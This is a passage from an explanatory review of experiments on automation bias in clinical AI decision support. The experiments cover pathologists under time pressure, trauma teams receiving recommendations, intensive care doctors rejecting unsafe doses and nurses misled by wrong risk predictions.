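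The review also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to check. Many researchers had thought it arose only when people did several tasks at once. If the difficulty lies in checking, it makes sense to look at how much people check.

Lyell and colleagues' 2019 analysis used the system's log of which handbook entries the students opened and for how long, and excluded the interrupted cases. The students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of cases, and 11 of the 120 never opened any. They opened the entry for the unsafe drug in 47.1% of cases without alerts and in 44.2% with correct alerts, which flagged the drug. With incorrect alerts, which did not flag it, they opened the entry in only 15.4% of cases.

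Students made more errors when they skipped the entry. With incorrect alerts, they missed the unsafe drug 82.8% of the time when they skipped the entry and 45.9% when they opened it. Without alerts, the figures were 57.5% and 35.4%.

Less checking explains only part of the harm, though. In these cases, students missed 47% of unsafe drugs without alerts and 77% with incorrect ones. If students with incorrect alerts had opened the entry as often as they did without alerts, but had otherwise kept the same error rates, they would have missed about 65%. Skipped entries account for about 12 of the 30 extra percentage points. The other 18 arise because students missed more errors whether or not they opened the entry. Some students could recognise an unsafe drug without the handbook, but the lack of an alert probably reassured them that the drug was safe.

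Nearly half of the students who opened the right entry still made the error. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and cite Manzey and colleagues' suggestion that people think less about information when they believe automation has already dealt with it. The same happened with some false alerts, where 45.9% of the students who read an entry contradicting the alert still withheld the safe drug. A hospital that recorded only whether staff opened a reference would therefore overestimate how well they were checking.

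Viewing times support this. When students opened at least one handbook entry, they spent 34% of their time reading the handbook if there were no alerts, 26.6% if the alerts were incorrect and 18.2% if they were correct. Students who made errors spent a smaller share of their time reading than those who did not. Complexity had not affected errors, but it did affect checking. Students spent 33.6% of their time reading in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. Given the typical length of each kind of case, that is about 55 seconds for the three drugs in a simple case and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one. Total reading time therefore hardly rose when there were more drugs to check, and the time per drug fell from roughly 18 seconds to 8.

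Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. But the students chose what to check, and someone who already suspected a drug would have been more likely both to read about it and to leave it out. An experiment that assigned some students to read the entry could separate the two explanations. The researchers also point out that the students had no time limit and none of the competing demands of real clinical work. A doctor facing both pressures would presumably check less.

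### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) imposed a time limit, which the prescribing experiment lacked. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists normally estimate by eye.

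The experts first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an AI model's estimate beside each image. The estimates came from a real model, including its mistakes, and were highly accurate for about half of the images. In each round, the experts judged ten images without a time limit and ten with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred three quarters of the way through the countdown, but the experts could still answer after it ended.

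Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could measure how far each expert moved towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the model gives 40% and the pathologist's final answer is 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway to the model's estimate. The weight is 0 if the person keeps their first estimate, 1 if they adopt the advice, negative if they move away from it and above 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined if the advice matches their first estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners using AI to assess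 cancer risk moved about 54%.

The pathologists' average reliance on the model rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one, a small but statistically significant increase. If the model's estimate was 20 percentage points from an expert's own, the expert would on average move about 11 points toward it with the time limit, instead of about 10 without. The experts' confidence barely changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the limit and 3.63 with it, so a confidence questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in reliance.

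These two averages come from a modified measure that counts movement toward and away from the advice alike. It divides the distance between the initial and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. In the example above, it also gives 0.5. But if the pathologist had moved from 20% to 10%, away from the advice of 40%, the ordinary weight would be −0.5 and the modified weight would be 0.25. An expert who ignored the model but happened to give a different answer two weeks later would appear to have relied on it.

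Estimates by eye vary, and hurried ones probably vary more. Without AI, the experts' average error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they had a time limit. Some of the increase in measured reliance could therefore reflect less consistent estimates rather than greater use of the advice. The experiment did not include a group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how much.

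The 2024 paper was mainly about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. When an expert and the model made similar mistakes, the model's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the model and 0.47 for the expert. Agreement also raised the experts' confidence, even though both estimates were wrong.

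Rosbach and colleagues expected a time limit to strengthen this bias but concluded that the limit weakened it. Without the limit, each extra point of distance between the expert's first estimate and the advice left the final answer 0.65 points further from the advice. With the limit, the figure was 0.56. Experts would produce the same figures if they always moved 35% of the way towards the advice without the limit and 44% of the way with it, so hurried experts may simply have moved further towards all advice. The researchers ran a second analysis to rule out a fixed weight as the cause of the pattern, but they did not run it separately for hurried and unhurried judgements.

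### Automation bias and anchoring among the pathologists

In 2026, the researchers reanalysed the same data to look for automation bias. They classed an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They then counted the cases in which an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice from the model, and found 38 in 560 judgements, or about 7%. In 29 other judgements, an expert corrected a mistake after correct advice from the model.

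By this count the model did slightly more harm than good, but it reduced the experts' average error. An estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% threshold, and a small change near the threshold can make a correct answer incorrect. Whether advice helps therefore depends partly on whether a few points of error matter in themselves or only when they change the treatment decision.

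| Pathology experts | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, 2024 analysis | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reliance, 2026 analysis | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of the model's estimate in the final answer | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
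| Correct answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but the errors they caused were larger. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as automation bias becoming more severe under time pressure. They did not test the difference statistically, and it could easily be due to chance, because each group had 19 cases and the errors varied widely within both.

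The reliance figures differ slightly between the two papers because the later one left out cases in which the expert's two estimates and the model's estimate were all identical. The later paper also measured anchoring, which is giving too much weight to information one has been shown. Under a time limit, the model's estimate had more influence on the experts' final answers and their own first estimate had less, so that the two had almost equal influence. This analysis supports the finding that reliance rose because it accounts for the direction in which experts changed their estimates. The evidence is not conclusive, because a hurried first estimate is a less reliable guide to what the same expert would say two weeks later, with or without advice.

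Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance. A supervisor therefore cannot tell whether a colleague's stated confidence in an AI-assisted answer comes from the colleague's own judgement or from the AI's agreement.

Relying more on the model under time pressure may have been sensible. The time limit raised the experts' average error by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by 0.5 points when they had advice, although the difference between these two effects was not statistically clear. Reliance is a problem when people cannot tell which advice to reject. The experts moved towards the model's estimates even when their own were better, though by less than when the model's were better.

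A countdown also creates artificial time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually hurry because many samples are waiting. Emergency doctors have a queue too, along with interruptions and patients who may get worse in the meantime.

### The trade-off between accuracy and time

The advice that leads to the most accurate decisions may not be the best advice for people in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy and speed in an online game where members of the public chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. Its recommendation was the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

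Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer first, which is meant to make people think before they accept advice, and could change it after seeing the recommendation. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned 316 participants to play for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers. The timers showed a recommended time of one minute per puzzle, but participants could take longer. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed.

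| Form of advice | No timer: average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance | Timer: average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After the participant's own answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the two forms of advice gave similar results. With timers, participants who saw the advice at once took 14 seconds less per puzzle, and their scores were not clearly lower. At that pace they could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 22. Swaroop and colleagues therefore judged immediate advice better for people in a hurry, even though these participants followed 59% of the bad recommendations. The time saved was worth the extra over-reliance here because most recommendations were good. In an emergency department, a single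 wrong answer can do far more harm than a half-minute delay, so immediate advice could be a poor choice there.

The best form of advice also depended on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied, then looked at those who had received a random mixture of both forms of advice under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the over-reliers scored 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way and were faster with immediate advice. The other group scored about the same either way on hard puzzles too, and finished sooner with immediate advice.

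A program could therefore have people who tend to over-rely on advice give their own answer first when a case is hard, and show everyone else the advice immediately. It would need to identify the over-reliers. Their behaviour in the first half of the game predicted their behaviour in the second, but personality questionnaires were of little use. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test a program that adapted in this way. In a hospital, the program would also need to identify hard cases before anyone has made a diagnosis.

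In an earlier experiment, 159 people played four five-minute rounds, with a timer in every other round. Once they had played with a timer, they continued to answer quickly in rounds without one. This suggests that habits formed under time pressure can last, so a doctor who gets used to accepting advice during a rush might go on doing so when the department is quiet. Every expert in the pathology study worked both with and without a time limit. If habits carried over between the two conditions, the true effect of time pressure could be larger than the difference between 0.49 and 0.55.

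### Why experiments on time pressure disagree

Outside medicine, the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. They also cite one study in which time limits strengthened anchoring on AI advice and another, about consumer prices, in which time pressure had no clear effect on anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task.

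A likely reason is that time pressure raises reliance on advice that is quick to read but slow to check, like the one-line risk rating in the first section, and lowers reliance on advice that is slow to read. Suppose a doctor has 20 seconds to judge a scan. Judging it alone would take 40 seconds, reading the program's answer takes 5, and checking that answer would take another 60. The doctor can finish in time only by accepting the answer unchecked. If the doctor could instead judge the scan alone in 10 seconds, but the program gave a page of reasoning that took 30 seconds to read, the doctor could finish in time only by ignoring the program.

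The pathology model's estimate was quick to read because it was a single number next to the image, but checking it properly would have meant counting cells. When a program's advice takes a long time to read, staff might open the program less often as a shift gets busier, even if they think well of it.

The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it falls before or after the advice appears. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Shortening the time before the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, but they usually relied on it less when they had less time after the recommendation. The second result seems to contradict the experiments cited by Hou and colleagues, in which people with enough time after seeing a suggestion followed it less blindly.

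The difference could depend on which answer stands if the person does nothing. Someone who has already given an answer keeps it unless they find time to reconsider, so a short time limit protects their own judgement, right or wrong. Someone who sees the advice before forming an opinion may have nothing else to fall back on, in which case a short limit favours the advice. The first case would apply to a trauma team that has already chosen a treatment when a recommendation appears, and the second to a doctor who opens a new patient's record and finds a risk rating already there.

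How researchers score unfinished decisions can have a similar effect. Choudhury and colleagues counted them as rejections, which lowered measured reliance. If the program had carried out its recommendation unless someone objected, the same delays would have counted as acceptance.

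## AI recommendations during trauma resuscitation

Trauma teams often choose a treatment before they have all the facts, so a recommendation that waits for those facts may come too late to influence the choice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied this problem in the care of severely injured children. During trauma resuscitation, the first stage of emergency treatment, a team looks for and treats threats to life. The ambulance crew reports what happened, the team checks the child's airway, breathing, circulation and mental state, and a doctor then examines the child from head to toe. The team's leaders usually stand at the foot of the bed and learn most of this by listening.

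The researchers focused on deciding whether the child needs a blood transfusion and whether the child needs a neurosurgical intervention (a procedure to treat a brain injury). Severe blood loss and brain injury are two of the most common causes of preventable death in these patients. More information would make both decisions easier, but waiting for a brain scan or other results can harm the child.

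### Designing the displays with clinicians

The researchers first surveyed 19 doctors at Children's National Hospital in Washington about what an AI system should tell them when a child might need a blood transfusion. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment. Fifteen wanted the probability that the child would need a transfusion, and 15 wanted the patient information behind the prediction. Only three wanted to know how developers had built the model, and three wanted to know how well it performed.

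Nine emergency physicians then commented on sketches of possible screens. They asked for an uncluttered display that made abnormal findings and changes over time easy to see. Some found a risk level hard to act on without a recommendation. One said that "medium risk" would leave them asking whether the system recommended the treatment. But the physicians also wanted to be free to overrule the system, and they worried about the legal consequences of doing so if the recommendation stayed in the patient's record.

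The researchers designed two displays in response. The first gathered the child's injuries and vital signs on one screen as the team reported them, highlighted the abnormal ones and used colour to show changes. The second added a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments.

### An experiment against the clock

The researchers tested the displays online with 35 clinicians from six American health systems. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care, and more than half were still in training. Each worked through 12 cases based on real resuscitations, which the researchers had chosen because a statistical model put the child near the borderline for one of the treatments. Two doctors had reviewed the records to decide whether each child needed blood. For neurosurgery, the researchers counted whatever the child had received as the correct answer,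 which assumes the original team was right.

In each case, participants listened to a recorded report that lasted 91 seconds on average, while a clock counted down. They could answer at any point, but had only 30 seconds to do so once the recording ended. Three cases had no AI support, three had the synthesised information, and six had the synthesised information plus recommendations, which appeared when the recording ended.

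The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, rather than using a real AI, so that each participant would receive nine correct ones and three wrong ones. They used wrong ones only for borderline decisions. They told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often. After excluding one participant who had trouble playing the videos, they analysed 816 decisions.

### Accuracy with and without recommendations

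Participants were right in 64.4% of decisions with AI recommendations and 55.8% without AI, according to *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, a summary from Drexel University, which led the study. Information synthesised by AI made almost no difference when it came without a recommendation.

| Share of decisions that were correct | No AI | Synthesised information | Information and recommendations |
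|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 55.8% | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| Final answer chosen during the recording | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Final answer chosen after the recording | 55% | 65% | 68% |

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with AI recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Mastrianni and colleagues found no clear difference in decision time between the three conditions.

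It is less certain that the recommendations themselves caused the improvement. The difference between the two AI displays could be due to chance. The displays also showed the same kind of information until the recording ended, but answers that participants chose before then and kept were already more accurate in the recommendation condition (64% against 55%). This is partly because participants replaced 16 wrong early answers after a recommendation appeared, which removed them from the early group, but including them would lower the 64% by only two or three points.

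Participants corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation in 15 of 408 decisions. These corrections account for less than four points of the 8.6-percentage-point improvement over no AI. Some participants may also have applied what they learned from earlier recommendations to later cases, which one surgical resident described as "learning from the AI". Chance may also have contributed.

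A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, compared with the 64.4% that participants achieved. Nobody had told participants how accurate the system was, so they could not have known this. Accepting every recommendation would also be a poor policy if the system's errors were especially dangerous.

### When the recommendation was wrong

Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and ended with the wrong answer in 34 of them. In 26 of the 34, they had already chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. In two, they switched to the wrong answer after seeing it, and in six they gave their first answer only after seeing it. The wrong recommendations therefore led to at most eight new errors, though the final answers alone might have suggested strong automation bias. The recommendations may also have discouraged participants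 from reconsidering some of the 26 earlier errors, since agreement with the AI made the pathologists in the previous section more confident even when both were wrong.

Mastrianni and colleagues found no clear effect of correct versus wrong recommendations on accuracy, but the test was weak because it included 134 decisions in which participants had moved on to the next case before any recommendation appeared. When participants saw the advice, 65% of their decisions were correct if the advice was correct and 51% if it was wrong. Some of that difference must come from the cases themselves, because the researchers gave wrong advice only on borderline decisions, which were harder.

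Correct advice rarely changed participants' answers either. They saw it in 203 decisions and still answered incorrectly in 69. The medical students in the prescribing experiment followed incorrect alerts far more often, but they were less experienced and saw the alerts while they were still deciding.

### Why participants set the advice aside

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. According to Drexel University, the 18 considered them only after making their decision, but the paper reports only that the advice often arrived after they had made an initial decision.

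Participants who considered the advice mostly used it as a check. An emergency physician said it usually confirmed the existing plan, and that disagreement was useful even if the AI was wrong because it made them stop and think. A surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting" because it led to second-guessing. Another emergency physician changed some answers without always being sure the changes were right.

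Several of those who ignored the advice thought it lacked nuance. Others distrusted it because it could be wrong and nobody had explained how the system was trained. One surgeon trusted colleagues' advice because their training was familiar, but did not have this reason to trust the AI. Only three of 19 doctors in the survey wanted information about the model's development, but the survey concerned a screen for use during a resuscitation, when nobody has time to read about training data. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest covering the system's development and accuracy in training sessions before staff start to use it.

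Participants also feared that recommendations would bias them or make them rely too much on the AI, and that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal action if they rejected one. A surgical resident who assumed the developers had trained the AI to the best standard expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency. Another resident thought overruling it would be hard but possible, since doctors already overrule test results that don't fit the patient. Participants worried much less about the synthesised information, which one of them called "pretty objective". But this information can still mislead doctors if it emphasises the wrong finding or leaves one out, and doctors who consider it neutral may not check it.

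Participants may have ignored the advice because they lacked time, because they distrusted it or as a deliberate safeguard. Running out of time explains little, because it happened in only eight of 816 decisions. In a third of the decisions with recommendations, participants moved on before the advice appeared, although they still had at least 30 seconds. The clock may have made them feel hurried, but the study had no group without a clock for comparison. The more obvious explanation is that the advice came late. In about half of all decisions, participants had already given a first answer before they heard the physical examination findings.

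Some of the 12 who ignored the recommendations gave distrust as their reason. Not everyone who left the advice unread necessarily distrusted it, because a doctor who has finished a case has little reason to wait for a second opinion, however good. The researchers did not measure trust with a questionnaire.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendations may have protected participants from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants who already had the right answer kept it in 29 of 31 decisions. However, the researchers chose this order, so participants did not adopt it as a precaution. Those who ignored the AI because they feared it would bias them came closer to taking one. This protected them from the AI's errors but also deprived them of correct advice, which was three times as common as wrong advice.

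Participants who ignored the advice may not have done worse as a result. After accounting for factors such as specialty, the statistical analysis found no lasting differences in accuracy between participants. However, it covered all 12 cases, including the six without recommendations, so it could easily have missed a modest disadvantage.

### From one person online to a trauma team

A real trauma team makes many of these decisions together. If a recommendation appears on a shared screen, the surgeon may accept it while the emergency physician ignores it, and a junior doctor may hesitate to disagree with both the AI and a senior colleague. In *Beyond Decision Making*, Mastrianni and Kmetz-Cutrone (2025) describe how agency can shift between members of such teams during an emergency. They also suggest that AI, like clinical guidelines, may influence how doctors are trained and what they notice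 in a patient. The online experiment could not capture any of this because each participant worked alone. Wolf, Maas and colleagues (2025) used whole-team simulations to study decision support for anaesthetic teams in operating-room crises, but such simulations require busy clinicians to be in the same place at the same time.

The experiment also could not show how a real system would perform. The simulated system received every finding as soon as it came up in the recording and never displayed a false finding. In a real resuscitation, an AI system might receive a finding later than the team does, or not at all. Its designers would also have to decide when it should give its recommendation. Early advice could stop a team from preparing blood that the child does not need, but it would rest on less information. If the system waited for more information, the team might already be acting on its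 own plan.

All six health systems had top-level trauma centres, so the results may not apply to a small rural hospital, where doctors seldom treat badly injured children and may want more help. Each participant saw only six cases with recommendations, too few to show whether they would come to trust the system or tire of it over months of use. They also knew that their answers could not harm a child. With a real patient in danger, doctors might be more cautious about the AI or more willing to let it influence their decisions.

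### Ambulance crews and acute stress

Hou and colleagues' interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians in the summer of 2025 give some idea of what stress might change. Nine said that, in their experience, people in a crisis fall back on their training and follow protocols rather than rise to the occasion. Some also described tunnel vision, in which concentrating on the most urgent task makes them miss other information. In an earlier simulation that Hou and colleagues cite, stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse.

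If crews fall back on their training in a crisis, they will probably use an AI tool only if they have practised with it until it is routine. Stress could also make the tool's advice harder to judge, because checking a recommendation against the patient's condition takes broad attention, which tunnel vision reduces. Hou and colleagues propose that AI should give no prompts that need evaluation during the most critical calls and should make active suggestions only during calmer ones. But they also propose alerts about overlooked findings when tunnel vision is likely, which would interrupt crews when they are most stressed. The interviews cannot show which approach is safer.

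The ambulance clinicians shared several of the trauma doctors' concerns. Nineteen worried about accuracy, and 11 about losing control over their work. Nine raised liability, and one said that a clinician who followed wrong advice from an AI would still be held responsible. Four thought that using AI might take too long, especially if they had to check its answers elsewhere. One predicted that crews would lose trust in a tool that lost its connection in the field and never take it out again.

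Most of these concerns were about imagined systems. Only six of the 25 participants used AI for work tasks such as writing reports or looking up a topic. The researchers asked participants what they would want from an AI that was always accurate, so the answers do not show how many errors crews would tolerate. One suggestion was a tool that double-checks a drug and dose before a tired clinician gives it. As in the trauma experiment, this tool would give advice after the clinician had decided.

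Fifteen of the clinicians feared that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention, but a trial in Taiwan suggests that a well-designed tool can reduce mental load. In *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress* (2026), Lu, Tang and colleagues asked 35 emergency medical technicians with less than three years' service to choose hospitals for simulated stroke patients. In random order, each technician spent 12 minutes with the usual dispatch information and 12 minutes with a program that ranked hospitals by the patient's chance of receiving suitable treatment. Their average workload rating was 35.5 out of 100 with the program, compared with 62.5 without it, and their average heart rate was 74 beats a minute, compared with 77.

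The program guided users through a checklist on a single page, so the improvement may have come from the checklist as much as from the ranking. Lu and colleagues measured workload, stress and ease of use, but not whether the technicians chose better hospitals. A lower workload could mean that the technicians had more attention for the patient, or that they stopped weighing the choice themselves.

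## Wrong advice about critically ill patients

Wrong advice did little damage in the trauma experiment, largely because it arrived after most doctors had chosen an answer. Three other research groups gave clinicians wrong advice about very sick patients, and their results seem to conflict. Intensive care doctors in London rejected most of the dangerous doses that a simulated AI recommended. In the United States, wrong predictions badly distorted nursing students' judgement of which patients were in danger, and made hospital clinicians worse at diagnosing respiratory failure than they were without AI.

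### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a room at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor saw six fictional patients with sepsis. After examining each patient and the records, the doctor prescribed the next hour's intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal.

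A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctors could change their prescriptions and ask for a second opinion. Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This question distinguished doctors who merely preferred another dose from those who thought the recommendation was dangerous.

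The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a very large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first patient always came with safe advice so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The doctors knew that it had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it on current patients.

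The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also report a figure of 92% for unsafe advice, which includes cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the doctors therefore stopped about 63, referred another seven to a senior colleague and let six through. Counting those referrals as stopped assumes that the colleague would have rejected the advice, and the increase from 83% to 92% was not statistically significant.

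It is fairer to compare the 29% for safe advice with 83% than with 92%, because the 92% includes requests for help and the 29% does not. Doctors wanted a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations. If those requests were included, the figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how many doctors both stopped the advice and asked for help.

In the formula for perceived errors, this makes *d* 83% and *f* 29%. The high *f* would matter more with a better system. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and the doctors responded at the same rates, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so 87% of their interventions would block safe advice.

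However, some of those interventions might be reasonable. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely for the same patient. A doctor who usually gives little fluid could regard a colleague's normal dose as dangerous.

Doctors could also stop an unsafe recommendation and still move their own prescription towards it. They changed their prescriptions for 46% of patients after seeing the AI's doses. On average, their noradrenaline dose moved by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had prescribed, which left more room to move. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations in the weight of advice, the measure used with the pathologists. The doctors who moved furthest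 towards the AI's dose tended to be the ones who asked for help.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but the equipment worked for only 19 of the 38. These 19 made an average of 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on the AI screen when its advice was unsafe and 700 when it was safe. This 37% increase suggests that the doctors noticed something odd.

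The doctors did not look more often at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that the doctors rechecked the clinical information to work out why a recommendation might be wrong.

The doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own doses a few minutes earlier, so they may have recognised an extreme recommendation just by comparing it with what they had prescribed. Eye-tracking cannot record that comparison. It would be less likely to reveal a smaller error, which a doctor might notice only by returning to the chart. Senior doctors made up 32% of those with eye-tracking data, compared with 55% of all participants, so the result is weaker evidence of how experienced doctors check advice.

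### Help and pressure from colleagues

Before they saw any recommendation, doctors wanted a second opinion for 40% of patients. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care asked for one much more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). The junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations, but they stopped or asked for help with 94% of them, compared with 91% for senior doctors. Neither of these last two differences was statistically clear.

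When junior doctors failed to stop the AI's advice, protecting patients would therefore have depended largely on a second opinion. The researchers asked only whether the doctors wanted a second opinion, and nobody gave one. In a real unit at night, the senior doctor might be busy with another patient and answer by telephone. A colleague who hears the AI's dose before hearing about the patient could also be influenced by it, and the second opinion would then not be independent.

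Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop it, mentioning the technology's benefits and limitations and the legal position. The doctor's decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors who had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation agreed to let it go ahead.

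With two cases out of 38, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 18%. It could also be higher among people who work together. The nurse was a stranger who could give only standard answers, whereas a junior doctor may depend on an experienced nurse's judgement every night or hope for a reference from the consultant who favours the AI. Festor and colleagues think that a short briefing on the points in the nurse's script might have prevented both changes of mind. The nurse also challenged doctors who had let the unsafe advice through, but none of them then stopped it. Few doctors had let it through, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a sceptical colleague could prevent such errors.

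### Why smaller errors could get through

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have inflated the rejection rate. A simple model can be used to estimate by how much. It assumes that doctors' own doses for a patient follow a bell curve centred on the generally accepted dose, and that each doctor stops any recommendation too far from their own. About two thirds of the doctors would be within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the accepted dose. The model matches the Imperial results if doctors tolerate a gap of about 1.06 standard deviations and the unsafe doses are two standard deviations from the accepted one.

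| Distance of the recommendation from the accepted dose, in standard deviations | Share of doctors who would stop it |
|---|---|
| 0 (safe advice) | 29% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 (unsafe advice, as in the experiment) | 83% |

An error half as large would get past half of the doctors. They would stop an error a quarter as large hardly more often than they stop safe advice. The doctors in the model are equally careful in every row, but small errors fall within the range of their disagreements with each other. The percentages are only illustrative, because real doctors judged two treatments at once and considered more than distance.

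A slightly wrong dose usually does less harm than a wildly wrong one, but a program that recommends slightly too much fluid every hour, or for every patient with a weak heart, could do considerable harm before anyone noticed a pattern. Dataset shift could cause such errors, because a model can become less accurate without producing absurd answers.

The doctors also had favourable conditions for catching errors, with no time limit and no other patients to care for. Those with eye-tracking data took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. Intensive care doctors normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. If a program recommended the target, an error might be harder to spot, and the nurse would see its effects before the doctor did.

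### Nurses judging who was in danger

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their study of a task in which wrong advice was much harder to dismiss. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. A display showed each patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others.

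The display came in four versions. One had no AI, one added a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care, one marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition, and one had both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured each change in concern against the difference between participants' ratings of emergencies and other cases without AI. If participants normally rated emergencies four points higher than other patients, a 100% loss would mean that their concern for an emergency patient fell by four points, to the level they normally gave a patient who was not in danger. A nurse with that little concern would probably see to someone else first.

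The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy without AI. Participants did not correct the algorithm in these cases, and its misleading predictions led them to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse. Participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong, according to Morey and colleagues, who do not think that laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI explains the result.

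These figures show why Morey and colleagues object to evaluations that report only an average. Suppose a program helps by 60% in nine cases out of ten and harms by 108% in the tenth, figures from the middle of the two ranges. The average would be a gain of about 43%, and a hospital could buy the program without learning that it might hide one emergency in ten. The average would stay positive until more than about 36% of the program's predictions misled nurses, a rate few hospitals would accept.

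Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives two minimum requirements for testing. Developers should measure the performance of people and AI together, and do so across cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. The Imperial experiment meets the first requirement but only part of the second, because its advice was either safe or extreme, with nothing in between. In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues add that developers cannot make a system safe only by correcting each failure they find, because tests always miss some weaknesses and a correction can create new ones.

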